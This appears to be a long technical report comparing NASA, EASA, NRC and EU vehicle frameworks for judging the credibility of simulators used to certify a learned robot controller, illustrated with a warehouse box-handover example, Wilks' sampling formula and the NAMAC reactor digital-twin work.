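The level for robustness depends partly on what share of the settings the team has varied to see how the result changes. Under NASA's guideline, fewer than 20% counts as "few" and earns a 2, 20 to 50% counts as "many" and can earn a 3, and anything above 50% can earn a 4. Varying six of 40 settings, or 15%, therefore earns a 2. The higher levels also require the team to know the effect of the most sensitive settings and of some combinations, but a team can't tell which settings are the most sensitive until it has tried them. Since simulated handovers take little effort to run, the company may as well vary all 40.

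The validation factor takes the operating domain into account. At level 2, the team need only have compared the simulator with reality under conditions "within the domain of operation". Those conditions must "significantly span" the domain at level 3 and "completely span" it at level 4. The referent must also be closer to the real system at each level. For the warehouse, a similar arm in a laboratory would be enough for level 2. Level 3 requires the company's own robot in a representative environment, such as a mock-up of an aisle, and level 4 requires that robot in the real warehouse. The simulator must also match reality on some of the important outputs at level 2, all of the important ones at level 3, and every output at level 4.

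Level 4 is therefore a strange target for a simulator meant to replace real trials. A company that has already measured its robot under the full range of warehouse conditions needs the simulator only for more runs under those same conditions. Those runs can still be valuable when the event is as rare as 1 in 1,000.

NASA allows one substitute for real measurements, which is to compare a fast simulator with a slower, more detailed one that meets the conditions for the same level. The company could check a rigid-box simulator against one that models crushed cardboard, but someone would still have to compare the detailed simulator with real boxes.

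Vague predictions can also pass NASA's minimum test of agreement. It requires only some overlap between the uncertainty ranges of the simulation and the referent, and leaves specific criteria to the project. A simulated peak of 118 newtons, give or take 40, would agree with a measured peak of 170, give or take 15, even though the first is below the 140-newton limit for a safe handover and the second is above it. The company should set a stricter criterion based on that limit.

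The use assessment also has a weak point at level 3. The proposed use only has to differ from earlier uses in minor ways and lie within the domain of verification, the range over which the team has checked the code and the numerical errors. Level 4 requires the use to be nearly identical to earlier ones and lie within the domain of validation. Suppose the company had used its simulator for several safety claims and then retrained the arm to move at 0.6 metres per second. If the numerical checks covered that speed and a reviewer considered the change minor, the new analysis could get a 3, even though nobody had measured a real impact above 0.4 metres per second.

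### Why the grades stay separate

NASA rejects averaging the 11 grades, which would give the warehouse exactly 2.0. The factors are largely independent, so NASA says to avoid "comparison between or combining of factor assessments."

In the warehouse example, the company could raise four grades by one level each if it hired outsiders for both technical reviews and used feedback to improve both of its management processes. The average would rise to about 2.4, but the simulated workers would be no more realistic, and the frequency of tugging would still be a supervisor's guess.

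NASA encourages projects to set a threshold for each credibility factor and show the achieved level next to it, for example in a bar chart. A manager can see that validation is at level 2 when the threshold is 3, and ask how the gap affects the decision. The report to the manager must also include the uncertainty in the results and any warnings or broken assumptions. NASA recommends adding dissenting technical opinions about whether the results are credible.

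Separate grades, like V&V 40, leave the hardest step to judgement. Two managers could look at the same chart and reach opposite decisions, but they would at least be arguing about the workers and the tugging, which an average would have hidden.

### When the simulator contains a neural network

The handbook that NASA approved in February 2026 has new guidance on artificial intelligence that serves as the model, produces inputs for it or automates part of the modelling work. One example is a neural network that predicts how the arm's motors respond. The learned controller under test falls outside this guidance, as it did with the FDA's, because the same network runs in the simulator and on the robot. The guidance matters for the company only if the company uses a trained network to simulate the motors, cameras or workers.

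For such a network, NASA wants evidence of where the training data came from and what assumptions went into them, how the developers built and trained the network, and how well it performs on independent validation data. It considers the choice of data perhaps the most important of these. The data should include abnormal conditions as well as normal ones, and developers should look for coincidental patterns and check that the data aren't "too clean", because a network trained on clean data may not cope with noisy real inputs. The simulators of walking robots whose training data contained no falls, and which then hardly ever predicted one, would have failed the requirement for abnormal conditions.

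The size of the network matters too, because one that is too simple can't reproduce the variety of the real system's responses, and one that is too complex may fit coincidences in the data. NASA also suggests showing that there are enough training data to fit every parameter with the necessary confidence. Taken literally, this is hard to do, since many useful networks have more parameters than training examples. Checking the network against the independent validation data is probably a better test.

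Sometimes a company can't obtain this evidence, because developers often keep training data private even when they publish a network's parameters. NASA accepts that this may make the model difficult or impossible to evaluate. Simulators made entirely from trained networks raise further problems, which a later section covers.

### Certification by analysis

Aircraft makers have long combined tests with calculations to show that a design meets safety rules. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft, uses the term "certification by analysis" for the trend towards more simulation and fewer physical tests. EASA's *Modelling & Simulation* (2020), a proposed memorandum on the structures of large aeroplanes, calls the term somewhat inaccurate because it implies that no testing is needed, which would be true only for a properly verified and validated analysis used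 within its limits.

The memorandum was still not final policy in December 2025, when EASA's *Overview of planned, under development, and final Certification Memoranda* showed that the agency was reviewing comments on it. The memorandum also doesn't specifically address multi-body simulation, which computes the motion of linked parts and which most robot simulators use. But EASA expects many of the memorandum's points to apply to other fields, and several suit the warehouse well.

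EASA asks a manufacturer to address verification, validation, errors and uncertainties, extrapolation, staff expertise, and record keeping. Expertise isn't among NASA's 11 factors or the 13 in V&V 40. EASA includes it because modern simulation software is "deceivingly simple to use" and inexperienced users can easily get wrong results. The same is true of robot simulators, which a newcomer can download and run in an afternoon. EASA also advises withholding the validation measurements from the analysts while they prepare the simulation. At the warehouse, the engineers who set the friction between box and skin shouldn't see the force-plate results until they have made their prediction.

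EASA treats extrapolation most carefully. The manufacturer can rely on the simulation if the intended use lies wholly inside the domain of validation, but needs more validation, usually from new tests, if it lies outside. For example, a model of a bird hitting a metal structure can't simply be reused for a composite one, because composites break differently. Partial overlap is the difficult case, such as when the maker of an approved aircraft wants to increase its permitted weight. EASA then relies on engineering judgement about how similar the two designs are, and advises manufacturers to discuss it early. Many small changes can also add up to a large one, so the manufacturer should assess their combined effect. A company that retrains its policy every month should likewise compare each new version with the one it validated, not just with last month's.

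EASA suggests setting a threshold on the simulated result, for instance 80% of the maximum allowable strain, and running more tests whenever the simulation exceeds it. For the warehouse, 80% of the limit is 112 newtons. Engineers could repeat every simulated handover above that force on the real robot with a dummy. This would catch cases where the simulator underestimates the force by up to 20% of the limit, but not those where it predicts a gentle handover and the real arm hits someone hard.

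The usual method of certifying an aircraft's static strength has a similar weakness when applied to a learned controller. A manufacturer typically tests the structure under loads that cover the critical cases as far as practical, then uses the validated model for the less critical ones. This works because engineers understand which loads are the most demanding. They can't rank cases as reliably for a neural network, so passing the tests that seem hardest gives less assurance about the easier ones. A policy may handle a 10-kilogram box safely and fail with a 6-kilogram one because the lighter box was rarer in training or reflects light differently.

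EASA's *Reliability of Composite Analysis*, a conference abstract, describes the certification of composite airframes as still heavily dependent on physical tests. The German aerospace centre, DLR, tried certification by analysis on the flaps of the Airbus A320, with the authorities on the team. According to Aviation Week's *DLR sees certification analysis helping mature tech soon*, the approach takes more tests at the start, "to gain trust". The savings come later, once there are earlier tests and comparisons to draw on, which a company with its first robot does not have.

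Some of the fastest changes in certification involve aircraft that take off and land vertically, including electric air taxis. Their designs vary so much that flight tests alone are impractical (FlightGlobal, *Complexity of eVTOL designs leads EASA to study modelling for certification support*). In September 2026, the standards body EUROCAE published *ED-342 "Guidance on Using Simulation in Handling Qualities Certification of VTOL"*, under which simulation can partly or fully replace flight tests of how an aircraft handles. For helicopters, *Preliminary Guidelines for the Rotorcraft Certification by Simulation Process* (2023) bases the requirements for a flight simulation on its influence, predictability and credibility.

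In the simulations that ED-342 covers, a real pilot is at the controls, so nobody has to model the pilot's behaviour. The warehouse company could copy this by having employees wear headsets and take boxes from a simulated arm. It could then observe hurried newcomers without risk to them, though they might be bolder than usual because they would know the arm couldn't hurt them.

### EASA's proposals for trustworthy AI

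EASA is developing separate rules for aircraft systems that contain AI. In November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a proposal with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA wrote it in response to the EU's AI Act and intends to extend the framework later to areas of aviation the Act doesn't cover. Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 and apply the general framework to the rules for each area of aviation. EASA's *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)* listed no such proposal among its newest entries at the end of May 2026, and the agency's account of its work for a September conference mentions only the first.

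EASA also publishes technical guidance in a series of concept papers. The latest, a draft from June 2026, is the first to cover reinforcement learning. It also covers advanced automation, in which the human user may be far away or absent (EASA, 2026). Comments closed on 12 August. As of late 2026, Europe has draft guidance for controllers like the warehouse robot's but no settled rules, and that guidance is for aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration, by contrast, is learning from individual applications before it writes general guidance.

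In its conference paper, EASA (2026) sorts AI systems into four levels according to the human role:

- Level 0 systems gather and analyse information without direct interaction with the user and without any link to decisions.
- Level 1 systems assist a person.
- Level 2 systems decide or act automatically under human oversight.
- Level 3 systems may operate with limited or no human intervention in real time.

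By analogy, the warehouse robot would be at level 2 during the supervised pilot, with a colleague at the stop button, and arguably at level 3 afterwards. The pilot's results would depend partly on the colleague's quick reactions. The company should count every press of the button as a possible violation, since nobody will be there to press it after the pilot.

EASA expects evidence that the system does its job safely within a declared operational domain, including in abnormal and extreme conditions. The developer must show where the data came from and whether they are representative, test how well the system withstands disturbances, and monitor it after deployment. When a policy is trained in simulation, the simulator produces most of the training data, so whether the data are representative depends largely on the simulator.

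Under EASA's rule for AI-based tools that aviation organisations use in their work, a tool may not need formal approval if someone fully and independently checks its output. If people rely on the output without such a check, the tool needs approval to a degree that matches the risk. The same logic fits physics simulators, although they aren't AI tools. In context B, the trials with the dummy check the forces the simulator reported, but in context A almost nothing checks the simulator's violation rate.

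### Learned controllers that have flown

Researchers have already flown controllers trained in simulation, as experiments, not as certified products. In October 2025, a team from the University of Würzburg used one to turn InnoCube, a satellite about the size of a shoebox, in orbit. The controller was a neural network that commanded the satellite's reaction wheels, spinning masses that rotate the satellite when they speed up or slow down. Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, who describe the work in *LeLaR* (2025), trained the network entirely in simulation. They then compared the satellite's real behaviour with its simulated behaviour, and the network with the satellite's conventional controller. The network performed robustly in repeated manoeuvres.

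The referent was nearly ideal by NASA's criteria, since it was the real satellite in its real environment. But the manoeuvres covered only part of what a satellite may have to do, so they would not support a high validation level for general use. A short series of successes also could not establish a low failure rate. These gaps are acceptable for a small research satellite, because nobody gets hurt if it points the wrong way.

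A racing drone called Swift has a longer record. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (2023), Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues trained its controller in simulation and used recordings of real flights to correct the simulated sensors and aerodynamics. They then raced it against three human champions on a real track. Swift won 15 of 25 races and set the fastest time. It lost four by colliding with its opponent, four by hitting a gate, and two because it was slower.

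The team compared Swift with people, and by that measure the transfer from simulation was very successful. Had the team measured collisions instead, the same 25 races would have given a rate of at least eight in 25. Swift's vision system also relied on the surroundings looking as they had during training, so a change in lighting could have made it fail. A racing team can keep the lighting constant, which isn't possible in a warehouse with windows.

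## Working from physical phenomena to a safety margin: the nuclear framework

Nuclear engineers can't run their most important test on a working power station, whereas Swift's designers could race the real drone and count its crashes. The test would mean causing a large loss-of-coolant accident, in which a main pipe breaks and the reactor's cooling water escapes. The reactor shuts down, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel, and emergency pumps have to refill the core before the cladding, the metal tube around the fuel, gets too hot. US regulations still require anyone who wants to build or run a reactor to analyze such accidents, and they limit the peak cladding temperature to 1,204°C.

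Most of the evidence therefore comes from computer models, which engineers check against experiments on smaller or simpler equipment. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, describes an acceptable way to build and check these models in its Regulatory Guide 1.203. According to the NRC's release notice, *Regulatory Guide* (2006), the guide is for developers, while section 15.0.2 of the agency's Standard Review Plan, *Review of Transient and Accident Analysis Methods* (2005), covers the same material for reviewers.

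V&V 40 and NASA's standard apply one list of factors to every simulation, while the NRC's process starts from the physics of one particular accident. Engineers first identify which phenomena determine the accident's outcome, then collect evidence for the model of each one.

### Requirements first, model later

The NRC reviews an "evaluation model", which includes the computer programs and everything else that affects the answer, such as assumptions, parameter values and the procedures for handling inputs and outputs. The warehouse company's evaluation model would include its list of scenarios and the supervisor's guess at how often workers tug at the box.

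Regulatory Guide 1.203 divides the work into four elements:

1. Establish the requirements. Developers specify the accident and the type of plant, choose the outputs that matter, and rank the phenomena that affect them.
2. Develop the assessment base. They gather the experiments against which they will test the model, and run new ones where the old ones fall short.
3. Develop the evaluation model.
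4. Assess its adequacy. They check each part of the model separately, then the whole.

An adequacy decision follows. If the model isn't good enough for the accident in question, the developers return to whichever element needs more work.

In this order, engineers decide what they need and look for data before they build the model. Robot teams usually do the reverse. They download a general-purpose simulator, train a policy in it, and then consider what they could measure. The nuclear industry also has general-purpose programs, and the NRC may review one separately to save time later. But the developer must state the range in which the program applies, and reviewers still check whether it suits the specific plant and accident.

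One reason for this caution is that such programs contain two kinds of equation. Field equations, such as the conservation of mass and energy, hold widely. Closure relationships supply the quantities that the field equations leave unknown, such as how fast heat passes from metal to water. They are often approximations that hold only in a narrow range. A robot simulator has the same structure. Newton's laws apply to any box, but the friction coefficient and the stiffness of the cardboard are closure relationships, so the satisfaction of thousands of other users is not evidence that the simulator models the company's cardboard correctly.

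### Ranking the phenomena

The usual tool for the first element is a phenomena identification and ranking table. Experts list every physical phenomenon that might affect the outcome and rank each by importance. Many tables also rate how well engineers understand each phenomenon. The NRC requires a relatively accurate model and a detailed assessment for the important phenomena, and accepts larger uncertainty for the rest.

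A short table for the warehouse might look like this, with peak contact force as the output that matters.

| Phenomenon | Importance | Knowledge | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker grabs early or tugs at the box | High | Low: 12 experienced workers | Record new and hurried workers in the supervised pilot |
| Camera error while the gripper hides the box | High | Low: few real images at close range | Record images and true box positions in every aisle |
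| Motor delay | High | Medium: recordings only up to 0.4 m/s | Record the motors at higher speeds |
| Crushing of the box on contact | High | High: force-plate tests with 60 boxes | Keep the detailed contact model |
| Box slipping in the gripper | Medium | Medium: dry cardboard only | Measure the grip on damp boxes |
| Flexing of the arm | Low | Low | Nothing for now |
| Air resistance | Low | High | Leave it out |

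The company knows as little about how its arm flexes as about how new workers behave, but flexing hardly changes the force, so studying it would waste money. Most of the budget should go to the first two rows. A team of robot engineers might well spend it on the contact model instead, because they know how to improve it.

The quality of a ranking depends on the people who make it. The NRC warns that the early stages can rely heavily on expert opinion, and wants developers to revise the ranking as experiments and calculations come in. *Predictive Capability Maturity Quantification using Bayesian Network* (2020) objects that the process lacks transparency because it leaves such judgements implicit, including which data are applicable and how to measure agreement. The company can reduce the problem by writing down the reasons for its rankings and testing those that are easy to test. If an engineer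 doubles the arm's flexibility in the simulator and the peak force changes by only 1 newton, the "low" ranking for flexibility has some support. This test works only for phenomena that the simulator contains.

The ranking is also specific to one type of accident. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the important phenomena differed so much between large and small pipe breaks that the industry used separate programs for them, each with its own validation. The reactor maker Westinghouse later developed a single method for all break sizes. The NRC requires a separate description for each class of accident even when one program covers several.

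### Separate tests, integral tests and scaling

Nuclear engineers test a model in two ways. A separate-effects test isolates one phenomenon, such as heat transfer from a single hot rod, and shows how uncertain the model is for that phenomenon. An integral test runs many phenomena together in a small replica of the plant to check whether the model predicts their interactions correctly. The NRC requires comparisons with both. For the warehouse, pressing a box against a force plate is a separate-effects test, and a complete handover to a dummy is an integral test. A later version of the NRC's *Review of Transient and Accident Analysis Methods*, written for a small reactor called mPower, calls for new experiments only where existing knowledge and data are insufficient.

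Integral tests can mislead because two errors may cancel out. The NRC cites a program that predicted peak cladding temperatures well while the core refilled, even though it got the proportion of steam in the core wrong, which strongly affects the temperature. Developers therefore have to compare the model with every important measurement, not just the one in the safety claim.

Cancelling errors are easy to produce in a robot simulator. If a box behaves like a spring, the peak force of an impact is roughly

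F = v √(k m)

where v is the speed at contact, k is the stiffness of the box and m is the moving mass. Suppose the simulator has the arm arriving 20% too fast and the box 31% too soft. The errors cancel, and the simulated peak force agrees with the dummy's sensor. Then the company retrains the policy, and the new version makes contact using a different joint, whose motor the simulator models accurately. The speed error disappears, the stiffness error remains, and a real force of 150 newtons shows up as 125. Had the engineers compared speeds as well as forces, they would have found both mistakes.

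All of these comparisons must use one frozen version of the evaluation model, because even small changes can affect results unexpectedly. The NRC allows a shorter review for changes to an approved model. After a small correction, developers may repeat only the tests it affects, plus some others to check that no other results have changed. A company that updates its physics engine between the force-plate tests and the 100,000 simulated handovers should do at least this much retesting.

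Since the replica is smaller than the plant, engineers also need a scaling analysis, which determines when a result at one size applies at another. They combine quantities such as speed, length and viscosity into dimensionless numbers and try to match the plant's values in the experiment, but usually they can't match them all. In a half-size replica with the same fluid, the fluid must flow twice as fast as in the plant to keep the balance between inertia and viscosity, but about 30% slower than in the plant to keep the balance between inertia and gravity. The NRC accepts that complete similarity is difficult, if not impossible. Developers match the numbers that govern the most important phenomena and count the remaining distortion as part of the uncertainty.

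The warehouse company can scale its contact tests in the same way. The ratio F / (v √(k m)) has no units and should stay near 1 as long as the box acts like a spring. If it stays near 1 from 0.1 to 0.4 metres per second, the engineers have some reason to expect 50% more force at 0.6 than at 0.4. If it starts to drift at 0.35 because the cardboard is crumpling, they have to test at 0.6.

### Comparing the uncertainty with the margin

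The final test in the NRC's process is whether the combined uncertainty is smaller than the margin between the predicted value and the limit. Suppose the limit is 140 newtons and the uncertainty is 9. A simulated handover that peaks at 118 newtons has a margin of 22 and passes. One that peaks at 135 has a margin of 5 and fails, even though the predicted peak is below the limit. Very imprecise predictions can pass NASA's minimum test of agreement. The NRC's test fills that gap by requiring a larger margin when a prediction is less precise.

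Developers can avoid part of the uncertainty analysis by making the model conservative, or biased towards bad outcomes. But the NRC points out that a conservative assumption in one part doesn't make the whole model conservative. This is a serious risk with a learned controller. An engineer might make the simulated boxes extra stiff, expecting higher forces. But a policy that backs off when it detects resistance will do so earlier with a stiffer box, so the simulated force could be lower than the real one.

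### Why 59 runs can be enough

When developers use a realistic model instead of a conservative one, they have to show that its results stay within the safety limit with high probability. They assign a range and a distribution to each uncertain input, then run the model repeatedly with new random values each time. A formula by the statistician Samuel Wilks gives the number of runs needed. *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017) traces the formula's use in nuclear work to the German safety institute GRS in the early 1990s.

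The derivation is short. Let γ be the coverage, the share of all possible runs that the engineers want to bound, and let q be the output value that a share γ of runs falls below. Each random run falls below q with probability γ. If the runs are independent, all n of them fall below q with probability γⁿ. In every other case, at least one run reaches q, and the highest result is then an upper bound for a share γ of all possible runs. To have confidence β in that bound, the engineers need

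1 − γⁿ ≥ β, or n ≥ ln(1 − β) / ln γ

For 95% coverage at 95% confidence, this gives 58.4, so 59 runs are enough. Coverage of 99% takes 299 runs at the same confidence. The warehouse target of fewer than 1 violation in 1,000 corresponds to 99.9% coverage, which takes 2,995 runs.

The formula doesn't include the number of uncertain inputs, so an accident model with 50 uncertain inputs needs the same 59 runs as a model with two. The method therefore appeals to people whose simulations are slow.

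The guarantee covers the simulated distribution only. It says how the model's outputs are spread, given the model's equations and the distributions that somebody chose for its inputs. If the highest force in 2,995 simulated handovers is 135 newtons and the simulator reads 10 newtons low, the formula still holds and the real robot breaks the limit. If workers sometimes reach around the box and the simulated ones never do, a million runs will not include it. (The same arithmetic works for real handovers, where it does say something about the robot. Those bounds come later.)

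The runs must also be a random sample of handovers as they occur in the warehouse. A test set with equal numbers of runs for every box weight and light level doesn't qualify unless the company reweights the results.

A company that keeps retraining a policy until a version passes, and reports only that version, cannot claim 95% confidence. A policy whose simulated violation rate is exactly 1 in 1,000 completes 2,995 runs without a violation about 5% of the time. If a company tests 14 such policies in turn, the chance that at least one passes is about 51%.

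Some statisticians dislike the method even for reactors. In *Statistical considerations on safety analysis*, Pál and Makai complain that a repeated search can easily give a higher limit. If an analyst does two independent sets of 59 runs, the second will have the higher maximum half the time. The guarantee allows for this, so it still holds, but an analyst could run the set twice and report the lower figure. *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013) proposes a sign test instead, in which engineers count the runs that break the safety limit and calculate a bound on the underlying proportion.

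Counting violations suits the warehouse better. The simulated rate of 0.2 per 1,000 is well inside the target, but a set of 2,995 runs would contain at least one violation about 45% of the time, which would put the highest force over the limit. With all 100,000 runs and their 20 violations, the company can say with 95% confidence that the simulated rate is below about 0.3 per 1,000. Pál and Makai also note that Wilks' formula changes when two or more outputs have limits. The company can avoid this by counting a handover as a violation if it breaks any limit.

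### Where a learned policy strains the process

In a reactor accident, the plant's design and the initial fault largely determine which phenomena matter, but in a handover, retraining the policy can change their ranking. Suppose the present policy grips boxes from both sides, and cutting the friction by 20% raises the simulated violations from 20 to 24 per 100,000. The company retrains the policy, which now grips the top edge because that is quicker. The new policy has 15 violations per 100,000 at normal friction and 90 with 20% less friction. Slipping now ranks high instead of medium, and the company has never measured the grip on damp boxes.

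The NRC's shorter review for small changes doesn't help much with retrained policies, because it depends on engineers knowing which tests a change affects. If someone corrects a heat-transfer formula, they can trace where the program uses it. But retraining alters most of the numbers in a network at once, so any part of the policy's behaviour may have changed. The safest course is to treat each retrained policy as a new class of accident and repeat the ranking. The company can automate most of this work by varying each phenomenon in the simulator and checking which ones now change the peak force. It can then call the experts back only when the ranking changes.

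Cameras are harder to fit into the process because perception has no equivalent of a scaling law. Part of the geometry does scale, since a half-size box at half the distance fills the same area of the image. But a modest camera image has about 300,000 pixels, and nobody knows a small set of ratios that would guarantee the same network output for any two scenes that share them. Two aisles can have the same average brightness while a strip of reflective tape in one of them causes a 5-centimetre error in the position estimate. So there is no known rule for extending good results from a mock-up to a real aisle, or from one aisle to another.

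The company needs scaling much less than a reactor builder does, because it can take the real camera into the real aisle at any hour. These tests sample conditions rather than establish a general law, so the evidence covers only the aisles, seasons and lamps sampled.

### NAMAC: adapting the process to trained networks

A group at North Carolina State University and Idaho National Laboratory has tried the NRC's process on machine learning. Their Nearly Autonomous Management and Control system, NAMAC, recommends actions to reactor operators when something goes wrong. It relies on digital twins, which represent the plant using live and past data. One neural network, the diagnosis twin, uses sensor readings to estimate quantities that no sensor measures, such as the highest temperature inside the fuel. Another, the prognosis twin, predicts the result of each possible action. *Development and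 Assessment of a Nearly Autonomous Management and Control System* (2020) describes how NAMAC then looks for the boundary at which a control action would turn a safe outcome into an unsafe one, and ranks the options by their distance from the safety limit.

*On the Formalization of Development and Assessment Process for Digital Twins* (Lin, Bao and Dinh, 2020) turns the four elements into five: setting requirements, building a knowledge base, training the twins, assessing them, and deciding whether they are adequate. The main change is that data once used only to test a model now also train it, so the team has to decide which data to hold back from training. The assessment still tests each twin alone before testing the complete system.

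The test case was a simulated accident in Experimental Breeder Reactor II, a sodium-cooled reactor in Idaho, in which a coolant pump partially fails. Too few real accidents have occurred to train a neural network, so the data came from GOTHIC, an industrial simulation program, using a reactor model that engineers had compared with experiments on the real plant. The test data deliberately included conditions outside the training range.

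Both twins had relative errors below 5% when tested separately. The team then assembled NAMAC and connected it to the simulated reactor. It never misjudged the consequences of an action within the training conditions, but misjudgements increased outside them. Some of its recommendations there were too cautious, and others could have led to component failure. Tests of the individual networks would not have revealed these errors. The twins' errors were also strongly correlated with sensor failures, the length of the input record and the chosen training target.

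Lin, Athe and colleagues (2021) explain in *Digital-Twin-Based Improvements to Diagnosis, Prognosis, Strategy Assessment, and Discrepancy Checking* that this first version was trained on only one type of event, in which one pump lost 50% of its speed in 50 seconds. It gave reasonable advice for losses of 50%, but its decision errors grew when the loss was larger or smaller. The team responded by using a wider range of simulated accidents and better networks.

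Lin and colleagues conclude that the process can find errors that would otherwise go unnoticed. This is plausible, but they didn't compare their results with those of a team working without the process, and a careful engineer might have run the same tests anyway. They also tested the assembled system on a reactor simulated in GOTHIC, the same program that had produced its training data. An error in GOTHIC would therefore have affected both the training and the test, as happens with simulator errors when a company tests a robot policy in the simulator it was trained in.

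In the 2021 version, Lin and colleagues accept a typical error of up to 5% of a quantity's normal value, a figure they take from earlier studies. This limit is also open to criticism, because it doesn't depend on the safety margin. For a temperature that is normally 600°C, it allows a typical error of 30°C, which is too much if the margin is 20°C.

The most useful addition may be a check that runs during operation. NAMAC's discrepancy checker compares what the twins predicted with what the sensors then show. If the difference is too large, it signals the operator to shut the reactor down. Wang, Lin and Dinh (2023), in *Data Coverage Assessment on Neural Network Based Digital Twins*, added a way to detect that a network has left its training range. In one version, they train several networks on the same data from different random starting points and measure how far their predictions spread:

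spread = average of (each prediction)² − (average prediction)²

The networks tend to agree where they had plenty of training data, but nothing constrains them to agree where they had none. In the case studies, the method distinguished familiar from unfamiliar data when the researchers chose the right technique and threshold, though they caution that one popular shortcut can considerably underestimate the uncertainty. *Trustworthiness Modeling and Evaluation for a Nearly Autonomous Management and Control System* (Wang, Lin and Dinh, 2024) describes a later design in which the checker orders a shutdown if the reactor has moved outside the conditions covered by the diagnosis twin's data, regardless of the predictions.

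The warehouse company could copy this by running several motor networks and triggering a fallback when they disagree. The fallback would have to be a slow retreat or a release of the motors, because an arm that freezes while pressing a box into someone's chest keeps pressing. The company would have to test the fallback as well.

Wang and colleagues also combine the evidence about NAMAC in a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities, to measure its trustworthiness numerically. NASA warns against merging grades like this. The diagram at least shows how each piece of evidence affects the total, but several inputs are qualitative judgements that somebody had to convert into numbers.

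### The NRC on machine learning

The NRC has not rushed to write new rules for AI. In October 2024 it published a review of its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, which, in the NRC's summary, found the framework generally sufficient, with some areas in need of clarification. An NRC official took a similar line in February 2025 but added that it is harder to verify that an AI system is explainable, according to Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025). The agency was then considering a central guide to AI. The NRC held a workshop on the possible gaps in September 2025 and published a strategic plan for AI the same month. In September 2026 the NRC (2026) announced another workshop, its seventh. (Readers who search its website should know that, after Executive Order 14434, the NRC now writes "SI", for super intelligence, where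 it used to write "AI".)

More specific ideas have come from Joshua Kaizer, a senior engineer at the NRC who has reviewed reactor models since 2006 and chairs ASME's subcommittee on AI and machine learning. Since its foundation in 1975, the NRC has reviewed data-fitted models of the critical boiling transition, the point at which heat suddenly passes much less readily from fuel to water. In *Credibility Assessment Framework for Critical Boiling Transition Models*, Kaizer, Anzalone and colleagues (2019) used that experience to develop what they call a generic safety case, which breaks the claim that a model is credible into smaller claims and grades the evidence for them.

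Kaizer's *Credibility Assessment Framework for Machine Learned Models, Revisited* tries to set out a credibility framework for machine learning in general. Kaizer argues that most credibility frameworks come from experience and expert judgement, and so may miss kinds of error nobody has met before. The new framework starts from axioms, statements that must be true of any credible model, and reviewers judge whether there is reasonable evidence for each. It treats physics-based models as a special case of data-driven models, in which engineers know more than their current data show.

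The framework applies the same axioms to the two types, which neatly answers the dispute over whether regulators should treat them differently. Kaizer submitted it as a conference presentation without a paper, so companies can't yet work through it as they can V&V 40. It also covers only models that predict physical values, such as a motor's torque, and not the policy itself.

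## What vehicle and industrial-robot rules ask of simulated tests

The medical, aerospace and nuclear frameworks do not bind the warehouse company, so it can choose which parts to use. A manufacturer of driverless vehicles, however, needs type-approval to sell them in the European Union. Type-approval is an authority's confirmation that the design meets the law, and since 2022 that law has included criteria for judging the manufacturer's simulator. The rules for industrial robots have no comparable criteria and rely mainly on measurements of the real machine.

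### The EU's simulation handbook

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers vehicles that drive themselves within a set area, along a set route between two hubs, or in a car park. It does not distinguish between learned and hand-written driving software.

A manufacturer that relies on simulated tests must write a "simulation handbook" for the authority and maintain it for as long as anyone uses the simulator. The handbook covers five subjects:

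- **Management:** The manufacturer stores every version of the simulator that produced data for approval, and traces each result to its version and settings. If the simulator contains random elements, engineers must still be able to repeat a run exactly.
- **Expertise:** The manufacturer explains why it trusts the people who validate the simulator and the people who run tests in it. The authority may not substitute its own judgement of them.
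- **Description:** The manufacturer sets out the purpose of the tests, the assumptions, the known limitations and the sources of uncertainty.
- **Data:** The manufacturer documents the measurements behind the validation and shows that they cover the functions it wants to simulate.
- **Verification, validation and uncertainty:** The manufacturer estimates the numerical errors, finds the most influential settings, compares the simulator with reality, and adds safety margins to suit the remaining uncertainty.

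Most of this resembles NASA's standard and V&V 40, including the use of influence and consequence to decide which simulators need the full assessment.

The manufacturer chooses the scenarios, outputs and statistical measure of agreement used to compare the simulator with track or road tests. The outputs might be the share of pedestrians detected, the vehicle's speed over time, or the moment it starts to brake. The manufacturer also has to set and justify the pass mark, because the regulation doesn't specify one. A single pass mark is unlikely to suit every test, because the same error can be harmless in one and dangerous in another. If the real car needs 0.8 metres more to stop than the simulated car, it will still stop in time when the simulated car stopped 3 metres short of the pedestrian, but will hit the pedestrian when the simulated car stopped half a metre short.

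The regulation is looser than it should be in two places. It lets the manufacturer validate the simulator's parts, the whole simulator, or some mixture, although errors in separate parts can add up or cancel out. It also relies on the validation scenarios being good enough that the simulator will work equally well outside them, which is a lot to expect. EASA usually asks aircraft makers for new tests when they use a simulator outside the scenarios in which it was validated.

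These weaknesses matter less because simulation cannot replace the physical tests listed in the regulation. Where relevant to the vehicle's operating domain, these tests include a pedestrian dummy crossing at 5 km/h, a cyclist dummy crossing at 15 km/h, another car cutting in, and a car in front braking hard. The authority must also test selected functions on a track, observe the vehicle in real driving conditions, and introduce faults to see how it reacts. Simulation is mainly for scenarios that are difficult to stage, but it can also help the manufacturer show that the vehicle is safe in conditions nobody tested physically.

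The authority must assess the manufacturer's documents. It may also check the complete simulator against its own physical tests, but it isn't required to, so a manufacturer could get approval even if no outsider has ever compared its simulator with a real vehicle.

### The UN rules and their dates

Many countries adopt the vehicle rules of WP.29, a United Nations forum. Its test method for automated driving combines a catalogue of scenarios with simulation, tests on tracks and real roads, audits, and monitoring after sale. WP.29 endorsed guidelines on these methods in November 2024, according to the session reports in *ADS*, part of GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules.

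In June 2026 the forum approved what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. There are two texts, under two treaties, and neither yet works like the EU's regulation:

- **Global Technical Regulation No. 26:** Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026), in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, date its adoption to 24 June 2026. It binds manufacturers only where a country puts it into national law. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road-safety agency, explains that each country in the treaty is expected to start that process but can decline if it gives its reasons.
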